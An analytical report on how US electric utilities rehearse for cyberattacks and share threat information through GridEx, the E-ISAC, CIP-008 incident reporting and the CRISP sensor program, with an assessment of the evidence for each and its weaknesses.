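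Measurement, however, became less rigorous when the exercises shifted from research to training. The Department of Energy describes six scenarios in which participants learned how attacks happen and how to respond, and then assessed their own utilities' security measures. The American Public Power Association collected praise from participants, mostly about the contacts they made. Scott Sears of Easton Utilities, a small public utility in Maryland, said the biggest value was working side by side with other utilities, including Eversource and Florida Power & Light. He also valued the presence of Australia's signals intelligence agency and a Tasmanian grid company. Such comments show that people found the week worthwhile, but not how long each team took to detect the intruder or whether returning teams did it faster.

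Few utilities will ever take part in a live-attack exercise. If twenty attended each year, it would take fifty years to reach a thousand, and by then most of the people who had attended would have retired. GridEx VIII reached more than 370 organizations in two days. Live exercises can still help utilities that don't attend, if the organizers publish what went wrong in enough detail for others to check their own systems. In 2018 the DARPA program manager, Walter Weiss, said the agency was preparing a public report on the program's main weaknesses. Such a report is more useful to a utility that was not on the island than news that the exercise went well.

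### Rehearsal and real emergencies

Large cyberattacks on power grids are too rare for anyone to compare how rehearsed and unrehearsed utilities respond. The best evidence on rehearsal comes from maternity wards, where emergencies are common enough for such comparisons.

One such emergency is shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Staff have a few minutes to free the baby, and pulling too hard can damage the nerves of the arm. A hospital in Bristol, England, made all its maternity staff practice on a mannequin every year. *Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott, Crofts, Ash and colleagues, 2008) compared the years before and after the training began. Injuries fell from 30 in 324 cases (9.3%) to 6 in 262 (2.3%), a relative risk of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57).

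That is a large effect on real patients, but a before-and-after study at one hospital cannot rule out the effect of other improvements over the same years. Randomized trials have been less encouraging. Fransen, van de Ven, Schuit and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*, randomly assigned 24 Dutch maternity units to a day of team training or to none. Complications overall were equally common in both groups (odds ratio 1.0), but the odds of injury from shoulder dystocia were about half as high in the trained group. Lenguerrand, Winter, Siassakos and colleagues (2020) introduced a version of the Bristol program in 12 Scottish units, in random order. *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* reports no effect on the main outcome, the share of babies in poor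 condition five minutes after birth. The units also found the training harder to organize than expected.

Together, the three studies suggest that practice helps most with a specific task that people will later perform in much the same way. The evidence that a general exercise broadly improves results is weaker.

The review after an exercise may matter as much as the exercise itself. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 people. Those who held a debrief, a structured discussion of what had gone well and badly, later performed 0.67 standard deviations better on average than those who did not. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person or team with a debrief would beat about 75% of those without one. Many of the studies measured performance in training or on simulated tasks, so the effect in a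 real emergency could be smaller.

How much of this applies to cyberattacks depends on the task. A stuck shoulder calls for the same few maneuvers each time, whereas a state attacker chooses the way in and may have read the utility's response plan. Practice in spotting last year's malware could be of little use against this year's. But some parts of the response hardly change between attacks. Someone has to decide whether to disconnect the substations, switch to the backup radio, call the neighboring utility and restore a workstation from a clean copy. I expect practice to help there roughly as it does in a delivery room, though I am inferring from one field to another. The interval between exercises also matters, and GridEx is held every two years, while Bristol's staff trained every year.

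Studies of real cyberattacks offer much weaker evidence. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* covered 550 organizations that had been breached. Breaches cost an average of $3.26 million at companies that had an incident response team and regularly tested their response plan, and $5.92 million at companies that had neither a team nor a regularly tested plan. The comparison does not isolate the effect of testing, because companies that rehearse also tend to have more staff, better logs and managers who take security seriously, any of which could lower the cost. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells incident response services.

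An exercise can find the right problem without leading anyone to fix it. In May 2016 the emergency services in Manchester, England, rehearsed their response to a terrorist attack. The police officer in charge of the control room was overloaded, and communication with the fire service broke down. A year later a bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. The officer in the same role was again overloaded and did not tell the other services that he had declared a terrorist attack, and firefighters reached the scene more than two hours after the explosion. John Saunders, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in its second volume (2022) that the police had known of the weakness from exercises and had not corrected it. A recommendation on communications that recurs after three GridEx exercises deserves attention because it may also point to a known weakness that nobody has fixed.

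### The organizers' answer

The organizers of these exercises would say that much of this criticism applies the wrong standard. They hold exercises to find gaps and build working relationships, not to score the players. Weiss told CyberScoop that the trials let utilities get used to a cyberattack before facing a real one. BloombergQuint's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid* makes a similar point about companies that know hurricanes and blizzards well but have never fought an intruder.

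If a poor result could reach a regulator or a newspaper, planners would write easier injects, and the exercise would find fewer gaps. Exercises can also introduce operators to their counterparts at neighboring control centers, which will probably get them answers sooner at three in the morning. This benefit is hard to quantify, but it is worth counting.

But an exercise can produce measurements without producing a public ranking. GridEx players send simulated incident reports to the E-ISAC, which could record how long each report took to arrive after the scripted event that called for it. The E-ISAC could then publish only the median and the spread, and repeat a similar event two years later. If the median fell from three hours to one, that would be better evidence of improvement than satisfied survey answers, and no company would have to let in an observer. The E-ISAC could also ask each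 organization to name one gap it had found, and ask a year later whether the organization had closed that gap.

Part of the second record already exists. When a utility uses GridEx to test the incident response plan for its high- or medium-impact systems, the CIP standards require it to document any lessons, update the plan and tell the people affected within 90 days. Auditors can ask for this paperwork, but it is confidential and would show only that the plan had changed. Someone would still have to find out whether the new plan works. Cancel made much the same point after GridEx VII when he said of its lessons that "we have no use if we don't put them into practice."

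## How the E-ISAC collects reports and issues warnings

During GridEx, players send the E-ISAC reports of invented incidents. The rest of the time, the center receives reports of real ones, and its staff try to use one utility's discovery to warn others before the same attacker reaches them. Utilities mostly decide for themselves what to report, and the organization that runs the center can also fine them.

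### From one utility's logs to another's

Suppose an analyst at a utility finds on Monday that someone tried to log in to an engineer's account on the company's remote-access gateway 200 times over the weekend and then got in. The engineer was away hiking without a laptop. The connection came from a rented server abroad, and the intruder left a small program on an office computer.

The analyst can report to the E-ISAC through its members' web portal, by email or by telephone. The E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* recommends the telephone for anything urgent, and staff answer it day and night. The center asks companies to report early, even if they know little, and to add details later. Helpful details include when and how the intruder got in, which systems are affected, and any indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the server's internet address or the program's file signature.

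E-ISAC analysts then compare the address and signature with earlier reports, CRISP sensor data and material from partners. *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (Ball 2025), the E-ISAC chief executive's testimony to a House subcommittee, lists Denmark's SektorCERT and the financial industry's sharing center among those partners. If two other utilities reported the same address last month, the Monday intrusion is probably part of a campaign against the industry, which the first utility could not have known.

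Next, the analysts draft a post for the portal, ask the utility for permission to publish it and agree on the wording with them (Ramirez 2022, *Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center*). They remove anything that identifies the company unless it agrees to be named. Deleting the name may not be enough. If only one utility in a region uses a certain model of gateway, naming the model identifies the utility, yet the model may be what other companies most need to know. The E-ISAC and the utility have to settle such details, which delays the bulletin. A member that wants to share information faster can post directly on the portal, with or without its name.

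The post also needs a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams around the world use to show how widely a document may be shared. Red restricts it to the people who received it. Amber lets them share it within their organization and with clients who need it. Green allows sharing across the industry but not in public, where the intruder might read it. Clear sets no limit. The labels have no legal force of their own, so the system depends on recipients following them.

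Once the bulletin is out, security staff at other utilities search their logs for the address and the signature. Most find nothing. A few may find the address only because the rented server also hosts ordinary websites. But one company might discover that the same intruder has been in its network for three weeks. If it removes the intruder, the first analyst's call has helped protect another company, whose own report to the E-ISAC can start the process again with better information. A company that keeps only two weeks of logs might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

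Indicators also go out of date, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes. Some intruders leave few files to search for. Ball describes how Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, went undetected for years partly by using legitimate tools already on its victims' systems. A description of such an intruder's habits stays useful longer than a server address, but searching for those habits takes a skilled person, and many small utilities don't employ one.

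### Automated feeds and exposure reports

The Electricity Sector Security Information eXchange (ESSIX) sends indicators and bulletins in a standard format called STIX, which members' security software can read directly. Staff therefore don't have to read a bulletin on a portal and copy the address into a search tool. But mistakes also spread quickly. If an analyst lists an address that belongs to a large cloud provider, firewalls that block it automatically may cut off legitimate traffic. A cautious utility would use the feed only to raise alerts and have a person decide what to block.

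Through VISOR (Vulnerability and Exposure Insight through Search and Organizational Review), E-ISAC analysts look for weaknesses in members' equipment without needing an incident report. They search Shodan and Censys, which catalog devices connected to the internet, for members' outdated software, unsafe settings and machines that outsiders can reach. When a finding is serious enough, they confirm that the machine is online and send the member advice on fixing it. Attackers can run the same searches, so the analysts try to find weaknesses before attackers do. According to Ball, Salt Typhoon commonly broke in through unpatched routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways. An outside search can often find these kinds of equipment, but VISOR cannot show whether an intruder is already inside a member's network.

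Some utilities send the E-ISAC a weekly or monthly spreadsheet of thefts, gunfire, cut fences and similar incidents. Six copper thefts in a year may look like bad luck to one utility, but the combined data could show that thieves are working their way along a highway. In return, each utility learns how its record compares with others' and which of its sites look most at risk.

When a threat is urgent, the E-ISAC issues an All-Points Bulletin or holds a conference call for the industry, often within hours. By December 2025, it had also held more than 25 training workshops since 2017 in which utilities plan a site's defenses around a specific kind of attacker. Its program for equipment makers and security firms had only 22 members, but a single supplier can warn every utility that uses its product.

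### Members and volume

The E-ISAC had more than 1,900 member and partner organizations in late 2025. NERC's *E-ISAC Celebrates 25 Years of Cyber and Physical Security Leadership and Collaboration* (2024) put the number at about 1,800 a year earlier. Ball told the subcommittee that the membership represents over 85% of the electricity meters in North America. Counting by meters gives most weight to large companies. The United States alone has about 3,000 electric utilities, and the 1,900 organizations include government agencies and partners from other industries, so a large share of small utilities must still be outside the E-ISAC.

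Utilities and others reported more than 4,500 physical incidents to the center in 2024, about 12 a day, according to NRECA's *2024 Threat Intelligence Year In Review*. Fewer than 3%, or at most about 135, had some effect, mostly through vandalism, theft, gunfire or tampering. Physical reporting is therefore routine for at least some companies, but the total doesn't show how many take part, because a few large utilities sending weekly spreadsheets could account for most of it.

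RH-ISAC's *Year in Review 2025* reports that 59% of members of the sharing center for retailers and hotels actively shared intelligence that year, with nearly 20,000 shares in all. That total is not comparable with the E-ISAC's, since a retailer may count each fraudulent web address as a share while a utility counts a break-in. The percentage is more telling because it shows how many members contribute. Even in this center, where sharing is common, about two in five members did not actively share.

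### A sharing center inside the enforcement body

NERC founded the E-ISAC in 1999, a year after President Bill Clinton called on the main infrastructure industries to set up bodies for sharing threat information. NERC's standards were voluntary until 2007, when the first mandatory ones took effect. From then on, the organization that ran the center could also fine the utilities that called it for help.

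In the Monday intrusion, for example, the intruder guessed a password, so a reader of the report might ask whether the company required a second proof of identity at login. The CIP standards require one for remote access to high- and medium-impact systems. If the gateway led to such a system and a password was enough to log in, an honest request for help would also be evidence of a violation.

NERC's board adopted a policy on this conflict on March 8, 2013, according to an earlier edition of NERC's *E-ISAC Code of Conduct*. The policy forbids E-ISAC staff to pass information about possible violations to enforcement staff, directly or indirectly, and forbids enforcement staff to seek or obtain such information from the E-ISAC. The second rule protects E-ISAC analysts from pressure by their NERC colleagues. Ramirez notes that people with compliance enforcement roles also cannot become members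 of the center, so they cannot read its portal.

The code does not give a utility immunity. Auditors can still find the missing login check in the utility's own records, and a company that has told the E-ISAC about an incident must still file any report the rules require. Ball said that general trends seen by the E-ISAC can also inform improvements to the mandatory rules. RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* reports that NERC has had to reassure FERC that this does not breach companies' confidentiality. Using trends this way is sensible and exposes no single company to a fine, but a utility that dislikes new rules may notice that its reports could help justify one.

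In June 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a voluntary successor to a commission on cyber policy that Congress had created, found that in-house lawyers still occasionally advise electricity companies to withhold certain information from the center. In Utility Dive's report on the finding, a NERC spokesperson cited the code, the separate staff and a firewall between the two networks, and said the arrangement had worked "effectively and without fail."

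Two specialists who talked to Utility Dive disagreed about how serious a problem the E-ISAC's link to NERC was. Ron Fabela, of the security company Xona Systems, called it a common concern that often hinders open sharing. Tom Alrich, a consultant, thought the worry was overblown. He said NERC had built a physical wall through its Washington office to separate the E-ISAC from other staff, but that even this had not reassured the lawyers.

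Even if the arrangement has never leaked, as NERC says, a lawyer may still see little reason to risk a client being the first whose information gets out. Two years later, Miller wrote in *Four Years In*, a commentary on incident reporting, that some utilities tell the E-ISAC only what the rules explicitly require because they fear compliance investigations or leaks. None of these observers estimated how many companies hold back, and the number is hard to estimate because a company that stays silent out of fear looks the same as one with nothing to report.

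Moving the E-ISAC out of NERC would remove the conflict but might do more harm than good. The commission concluded that the E-ISAC would probably lose important funding and relationships if it moved, and saw no obvious solution. Much of the center's money comes from charges NERC collects from the whole industry. An independent center would probably have to rely on membership fees, and small utilities might be the first to stop paying. Fabela suggested that CISA could run the center, though he warned that federal agencies tend to lag behind private companies in this field. Utilities that distrust NERC might also distrust a government department just as much.

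The industry currently has some influence through the Member Executive Committee, a group of utility leaders that advises the E-ISAC. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) includes an agenda with time for the committee's chair to address the board.

### Incident reports that utilities must file

Utilities must report some incidents. The standard CIP-008 used to require a report only when an intrusion had disrupted the equipment that runs the grid. In 2018 FERC ordered NERC to widen it, and the new version, CIP-008-6, took effect in January 2021. Utilities must now also report attempts to break into high- and medium-impact systems, or into the electronic boundary and access controls that protect them. Each report must describe how the attacker got in or tried to, how far they got and any effect on operations. Utilities must report a successful intrusion within one hour and an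 attempt by the end of the next day.

Utilities must send these reports to both CISA and the E-ISAC. The E-ISAC promises to stay out of enforcement, and its staff may not tell auditors that a report came in late. An auditor who wants to check must ask the utility for its dated copy.

Utilities filed very few reports under the wider rule: two in 2021, eight in 2022 and three in each of the next two years. None of the 16 described a successful intrusion. Utilities filed one report in 2025, the lowest total on record, RTO Insider reported in March 2026.

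NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) describes the three cases from 2024 without naming the companies. In the first, a utility's monitoring system raised 20 alerts about failed logins to a medium-impact system. The attempts came from addresses in Wyoming and Florida but used the same username, so the utility suspected a single attacker. In the second, attackers tried to guess passwords in two waves about a month apart. They got into none of the systems that control the grid, but the second wave locked about 20 people out of their accounts and tied up the company's help desk. In the third case, someone abroad scanned a network used to control grid equipment, and the firewall blocked the traffic after the first connections.

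Any machine on the public internet receives scans and password guesses all day. If every one counted as an attempt, a single utility could file hundreds of reports a week. Under the standard, each company defines "attempt" for itself, so a company that would rather not file can choose a narrow definition. The fall to one report is therefore weak evidence that attacks became rarer. In 2025, Ball told Congress that Chinese cyber activity was still growing more sophisticated.

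Miller also finds the published reports too thin to help defenders. They don't link the incidents to any known hacking group or campaign, or explain which defenses could have worked better. In the first case, the attacker was trying to log in through an intermediate system, a relay machine that a utility normally keeps behind its corporate firewalls. Miller's strongest criticism is that the report doesn't explain how the attacker got that far, which defenders would most want to know. NERC's chart of attack methods also wrongly includes "MITRE ATT&CK", a public catalog of methods, as a category.

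NERC replies in part that the published summary has to protect the companies. The E-ISAC can send its members more detail than NERC files in public. NERC agrees that the standard needs work on the definition of an attempt. In July 2023 it appointed a team to write a minimum expectation for what utilities must report. The team was still drafting in March 2025, and Miller describes the project as low priority.

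### Alerts that require an answer

Acting on most E-ISAC bulletins is voluntary. NERC can also send alerts at three levels to the companies it regulates.

| Level | Name | What it contains | Must recipients answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Industry Advisory | Information | No |
| 2 | Recommendation to Industry | Actions that NERC advises | Yes |
| 3 | Essential Actions | Actions that NERC considers essential; its board must approve the alert | Yes |

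A company can respond to an alert at either of the two upper levels by saying that it has not taken the recommended actions. NERC issued its first Level 3 alert in May 2023, to prepare the grid for extreme cold.

One alert can lead to another at a higher level, as happened with data centers. In September 2025 NERC issued a Level 2 alert about large computing loads. The answers suggested that such loads could grow exponentially within four years and that the industry needed to act immediately. NERC used those answers to decide what to ask for in the Level 3 alert that followed in 2026.

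Ball lists SolarWinds and the Log4j software flaw among the subjects of security alerts. In 2020, Russian state hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, which makes network software. Manny Cancel, then head of the E-ISAC, told reporters in April 2021 that about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities sharing data with NERC had installed the affected software. The hackers went on to exploit only a small fraction of SolarWinds customers. Voluntary reports probably could not have produced Cancel's figure, because utilities without the software would have had no reason to report.

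Making reports mandatory can also make them arrive sooner. When large numbers of solar plants disconnect unexpectedly, the event often falls below the threshold for a mandatory report, and NERC has relied on utilities to describe it voluntarily. According to the papers for its June 2026 board meeting, those voluntary reports take much longer to arrive, so NERC proposed to make them mandatory. Equipment faults are less embarrassing than break-ins, so companies that are slow to report faults voluntarily are unlikely to report break-ins any faster. But a mandatory rule may still produce hardly any reports if it lets each company define its key term, as the CIP-008 figures show.

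### How useful members find the center

The E-ISAC's guide quotes two people who answered a 2023 survey by J.D. Power, a market research firm. One calls the center the "gold standard" for sharing in the sector, and the other says it provides useful intelligence that guides their company's security work. The guide gives no scores and doesn't say who paid for the survey, though J.D. Power usually does such work for a client, so it was probably the E-ISAC or NERC. The center also chose which answers to print. The quotations show that some members are satisfied, but not how many, or whether the center helped anyone stop an attack.

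Another testimonial in the guide comes closer to showing a defensive effect. An unnamed security specialist, whose company shares physical incident reports in bulk, says the E-ISAC's analysis helped the company rework protection at several critical sites and led to a "significant reduction in incidents." The guide gives no figures for the reduction. Companies also tend to rework a site after an unusually bad year, and the next year would often be better anyway. Comparing these sites with similar ones the company left alone would help show how much of the reduction came from the changes, and the E-ISAC may already have the data for this in its members' spreadsheets.

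The speed of the E-ISAC's warnings is harder to judge from outside. The E-ISAC can reach the industry within hours of a major event, but Ball's example of a rapid warning concerned a report on the Chinese group Volt Typhoon that the US government and Microsoft had published themselves. A large utility's security team could have read the original the same day. For that team, the E-ISAC mainly adds advice specific to electricity and a call where the team can question its analysts. A cooperative with a two-person IT department gains more, because it may have no one to follow such reports.

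Some E-ISAC warnings are unavailable elsewhere because they start with something a utility discovered privately, so they depend on companies continuing to share what they find. When the main federal law protecting such sharing lapsed at the end of September 2025, NERC's *Statement on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) urged utilities to keep reporting to the E-ISAC and pointed to the center's own confidentiality rules.

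## How CRISP monitors utility networks

CRISP uses sensors to record the traffic between participating utilities and the internet, and analysts elsewhere search the records for intruders that the utilities may have missed. This doesn't depend on a utility noticing and reporting an incident, which is how the E-ISAC usually learns of one.

### From the firewall to the laboratory

The sensor outside each participant's firewall, called an information sharing device, reads a copy of the traffic. It therefore cannot slow the network or disconnect the company if the sensor fails, but it cannot block an attack either.

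Suppose an intruder has put a program on an accountant's computer that contacts a rented server abroad at 2:10 every night to fetch instructions. The device records the time, the internet addresses at both ends and the amount of data. It then encrypts this record in a batch with many others and sends the batch for analysis. In 2016 the data went to two Department of Energy laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Argonne, according to *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* (Behr, 2016).

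Analysts at PNNL and the E-ISAC do the unclassified part of the work, comparing the records with known indicators of compromise and with traffic at other participants. One computer sending a few hundred bytes a night looks harmless, but a pattern of computers at four utilities contacting the same obscure server at regular intervals warrants investigation.

Government analysts also compare the data with classified intelligence. For example, an intelligence agency may have learned from an informant inside a foreign service that the service rents a particular server. If the agency published the server's address, the foreign service would probably abandon the server and start looking for the informant. The government can instead check the utilities' traffic for the address on a classified system, without giving the address to every utility. When it finds a match, it still has to decide how much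 to tell the affected utility. An address and a range of dates may be enough, without revealing the source.

The utility then receives a site alert, and its staff have to find the accountant's computer. This can be difficult because the sensor records only public internet addresses, and the computers in an office usually share a few of them. The alert therefore identifies the company but not the computer, so staff must search the firewall's logs for the one that made the connection at 2:10.

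Utilities without a sensor can benefit too. Ball told Congress that the E-ISAC passes on indicators from CRISP through its members' portal. He also said that E-ISAC analysts search the CRISP data on their own initiative, in addition to the automatic comparisons. When a new attack method comes to light, analysts can look for earlier uses of it that nobody recognized at the time.

According to the E-ISAC's guide, participants keep ownership of their data and can ask the analysts directly what an alert means and how to respond.

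### Cost and coverage

CRISP grew out of a Department of Energy program that began in about 2006. NERC took over managing CRISP in 2014, and it became fully operational the next year. By mid-2016 it had a budget of $8 million and several dozen participants, all large utilities. Behr reported that the participants paid most of the cost. NERC and the department would not discuss the price of joining, but industry officials said it was several hundred thousand dollars, plus almost as much each year.

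The budget is consistent with that estimate. If 36 companies had shared the $8 million equally, each would have paid about $220,000 a year. A large utility can easily afford this, but a rural cooperative would probably get more from hiring two security analysts for the same money.

Cheaper ways to use government intelligence existed even then. The Department of Homeland Security gave away a feed of suspicious addresses. It also supplied classified indicators to approved security companies, which used them to filter customers' traffic for around $5,000 a month. Unlike CRISP, the filtering could block an attack, but it did not include analysts who compared a customer's traffic with that of dozens of other power companies.

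In 2018, the Department of Energy began paying for some smaller utilities to join CRISP, under a program named CRISP +30. The program has cost about $3 million a year, or $100,000 per utility if the "30" means thirty utilities. Some of these utilities have few customers but supply military sites in remote areas, so an attacker might care about them more than their size suggests. The department began a similar pilot for oil and gas companies the same year, and CRISP is now open to them.

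CRISP covers more than 90% of US electricity customers, according to the most recent figure, which Ball gave in December 2025. Articles about CRISP often say 75%, which is out of date. Behr reported three-quarters of the population in 2016, and the Department of Energy gave roughly 75% of customers in December 2020. PNNL's undated *Grid Cybersecurity* puts participants' share of the nation's electricity at more than 80%.

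Ball did not say how many companies that is, but the budget allows a rough guess. At the 2016 average of $220,000 per company, CRISP's $10.0 million for 2026 would pay for about 45 companies, plus any the department pays for separately. Prices have risen since 2016, which would lower the number, and smaller companies may pay less, which would raise it.

Even a hundred participants would be a small fraction of the roughly 3,000 US utilities. They can still serve a very large share of customers, because one company with 5 million customers has as many as 250 cooperatives with 20,000 each. The share of customers covered also includes every customer of a participating company, even if the sensor monitors only part of that company's network.

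### How more sensors raise the chance of detection

A utility could buy its own border sensor, but a shared program can use data from one company's sensor to detect an attack on another, because attackers often use the same servers against several victims.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each participant's sensor has a 5% chance of recording a connection that analysts can recognize as going to an attacker's reused servers. If the chances are independent, the probability that all *n* sensors miss the attacker is 0.95^*n*, and the probability that at least one records such a connection is 1 − 0.95^*n*. The second probability is about 23% with five participants and about 95% with 60.

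Treating the sensors as independent is optimistic. For example, half of all attackers might reuse their servers while the other half rent a new one for each victim. If each sensor had a 10% chance of detecting an attacker in the first group and no chance of detecting one in the second, the average would still be 5%.

| Participants | Chance of detection if sensors are independent | Chance if half of attackers never reuse a server |
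|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% |
| 90 | 99% | 50% |

With five participants, the chance of detection is almost the same under either assumption. With 60, it falls from 95% under one to 50% under the other, and adding more sensors hardly raises the lower figure. Attackers who rent separate servers are also likely to be the best funded, including the state hackers CRISP is meant to find. Classified intelligence can help because an agency spying on the attackers may learn about a new server before they use it.

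Detection at one company also does little to protect the others until they hear about it. In the 60-company example, an average of three sensors record the attacker. How soon the other 57 companies are warned depends on how quickly analysts recognize the connection, agree on what they may disclose and send out a report.

### False matches

Harmless traffic can also match a listed address, for example when an attacker gives up a server and a florist takes over its address.

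Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 60 sensors records 10 million connections a day, and that one harmless connection in a million matches something on the list. The program records 600 million connections and produces about 600 false matches every day. If an attacker makes three connections that day and all three match, only 3 of the 603 matches are real, or about 0.5%. Checking all 603 matches at 15 minutes each would take about 150 hours, which is a full day's work for 19 people.

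A false-match rate of one in a million is too high when real attacks are this rare. At one in 100 million, analysts would face six false matches and three real ones, and could check them all in a morning. They can get closer to that rate by treating repeated connections to one server as a single case, by removing large hosting companies from the list, or by looking for a second sign, such as contact at the same time every night. Each of these filters can also hide a real intruder. For example, a capable attacker may choose a large hosting company because defenders are reluctant to treat its addresses as suspicious.

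The Department of Energy (DOE) has had similar trouble with the indicators it receives from other agencies. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023) reports that DOE received 428,391 indicators and defensive measures from the Department of Homeland Security in 2021, but only 46,670 in 2022. A DOE official attributed the 89% drop to better selection by the sender. Officials also complained that many indicators in a separate tool, run by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, had inconsistent or inaccurate labels. If an address is mislabeled, an analyst may not know whether a match points to a foreign intelligence service or a spammer.

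That feed had closed by the time of the next evaluation, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026), which covers 2023 and 2024. Officials now reported "information-sharing fatigue" from the number of indicators that the department and its industry partners were receiving. The inspector general found no effect on sharing. But tired recipients would leave more indicators unread without changing how many agencies send, so a count of shared indicators would not reveal the problem.

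### What a border sensor misses

An intruder who gets past the firewall can move from one office computer to another without sending anything across the network's border. The CRISP device records the first connection in and any later connections out, but not what the intruder does inside the network. That activity may be the best evidence of some attackers. The security company Dragos investigated the Chinese group Volt Typhoon's intrusion at a small Massachusetts utility and, as quoted by Greig, advised looking for unusual movement inside the network and checking suspicious activity by ordinary employee accounts.

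Encryption hides the content of most traffic that crosses the network border, but analysts can still learn which addresses communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. This is often enough to raise suspicion, for instance if a workstation that normally sends a few megabytes a day uploads 40 gigabytes on a Sunday night. It usually isn't enough to tell whether the upload was a theft or a backup.

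An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can look like an employee working from home. A foreign address would normally reveal the intrusion, but Volt Typhoon routes its connections through home and small-office routers that it has taken over, so a connection to a utility in Ohio may come from a dentist's office in Ohio. Ball also told Congress that, when it can, the group avoids multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A list of hostile addresses helps against such an attacker only if somebody has already worked out which routers the group controls.

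Attackers can also replace those routers. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had disrupted Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked devices. WaterISAC's *CISA and FBI Release Joint Statement as Volt Typhoon’s Botnet Resurfaces* (2024) reports that SecurityScorecard researchers found the network rebuilt by November. Defenders who added the old addresses to their filters in January would have needed a new list within the year.

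Cloud services create another gap. If a utility keeps its email with a cloud provider, an intruder with an employee's password can read it from anywhere, and the traffic never passes the utility's firewall or the CRISP sensor beside it. Traffic also bypasses both if it travels through a cellular modem that a contractor attached to a piece of equipment and did not report.

Utilities can fill some of these gaps themselves. For example, the new CIP standard on monitoring inside critical networks will require sensors where CRISP has none. These sensors will cover only the systems that matter most to the bulk grid, while CRISP covers the border of the office network, where many intruders start.

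### Extending CRISP to control systems

CRISP collects data from office networks (IT), but an attacker who wants to cut off power eventually has to reach operational technology (OT), the systems that control equipment. In December 2020 the Department of Energy announced a pilot to combine CRISP with Essence, an OT sensor platform developed by NRECA, the rural cooperatives' association.

OT traffic is in some ways easier to monitor than office traffic because it is more repetitive. Office workers visit new websites every day, while a control center polls the same substations for the same measurements every few seconds, for years. A new computer that starts sending commands to a breaker therefore stands out immediately.

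Essence also checks whether the contents of messages are consistent with the physics of the grid. Suppose a substation reports an open breaker, which should stop the current, but a meter farther along the line still shows 400 amps. At least one report must be wrong, perhaps because the meter is broken or an intruder is sending false data to the control room. An analyst with only a list of hostile addresses would miss this, because both messages come from the utility's own equipment.

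The pilot was to analyze OT data together with CRISP's IT data. This could connect, for example, a suspicious login to the office network on Tuesday with a strange command to a substation on Friday. If separate teams investigated the two events, each might look like an error.

The department's announcement sets out these aims but predates any results. The E-ISAC's current guide, written more than five years later, describes CRISP as a service for participants' IT networks and does not mention Essence. The pilot therefore does not seem to have made OT monitoring a normal part of the program. Utilities would have reason to be reluctant, because data from a control network shows how a utility runs its equipment and which parts matter most, so a copy held elsewhere would be valuable to an attacker. Operators also dislike attaching anything new, even a passive device, to systems that must not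 stop.

### The Energy Threat Analysis Center

By matching addresses, analysts can learn that a hacking group has contacted a utility, but not what the group wants. In 2023 the Department of Energy started a pilot called the Energy Threat Analysis Center (ETAC) to help answer such questions. The department describes it as a partnership in which government and industry experts analyze threats by combining companies' data and knowledge with government intelligence.

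For example, intelligence analysts might learn that foreign hackers are collecting manuals for one model of protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault. The analysts may not know why. A utility engineer could tell them that the model is common at large power plants, and that a small change to one setting would make it disconnect a healthy line. The analysts would then know what to look for, and utilities could check that setting.

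Ball told Congress that members meet regularly in classified and unclassified settings. They have worked on threats from Russia's war in Ukraine, compromised suppliers and weaknesses in OT. The E-ISAC takes part. The center is also meant to be the energy branch of a wider collaboration run by CISA.

On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the center a firmer legal basis. The bill would extend the underlying program's authorization, which covered 2022 through 2026, to 2031 (Congressional Record, 2026). It would also exempt information shared through the program from federal and state disclosure laws. Companies would have less reason to fear that a journalist or competitor could obtain their reports, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the center is useful.

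The bill would give the secretary of energy "sole and unreviewable discretion" over whom to help, so a utility could not demand a briefing even if its neighbor had received one. This would let the government protect its sources and move quickly, but it may also favor large companies that already know the right officials.

The House passed a separate bill for small utilities on the same day. It would authorize $250 million over five years for security technology and participation in information-sharing programs, and the money could cover CRISP fees. Both bills then needed the Senate's approval (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *House Passes Energy and Commerce Legislation to Strengthen Grid and Cyber Security*, 2026).

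### Evidence that CRISP finds intruders

The best public evidence for CRISP is its early reporting on Volt Typhoon. According to Ball, the program began reporting on the group to participants and the Department of Energy in October 2022. Microsoft and US agencies did not describe the group publicly until seven months later, in May 2023. That lead is an advantage against an attacker that aims to stay hidden for years, and Ball said it let the industry prepare defenses early.

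He did not describe a case, even an anonymous one, in which CRISP had exposed the group at a utility, or say that any participant had removed an intruder because of the reports. It is also unclear how much the sensors contributed. Analysts may have noticed odd traffic and worked out what it was, or an intelligence agency may have told them what to look for. If an agency told them, the government might have given the same warning without the sensors, although the sensor data would still have shown which utilities had a problem.

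Volt Typhoon got into the Massachusetts utility in about February 2023, four months after CRISP began reporting on the group. The utility learned of the intrusion that November, when the FBI called. A town utility may never have received the CRISP reports, or may have had nobody with time to act on them, so the case is weak evidence against the program. But it suggests that what large utilities and government analysts know can take a long time to reach a small utility.

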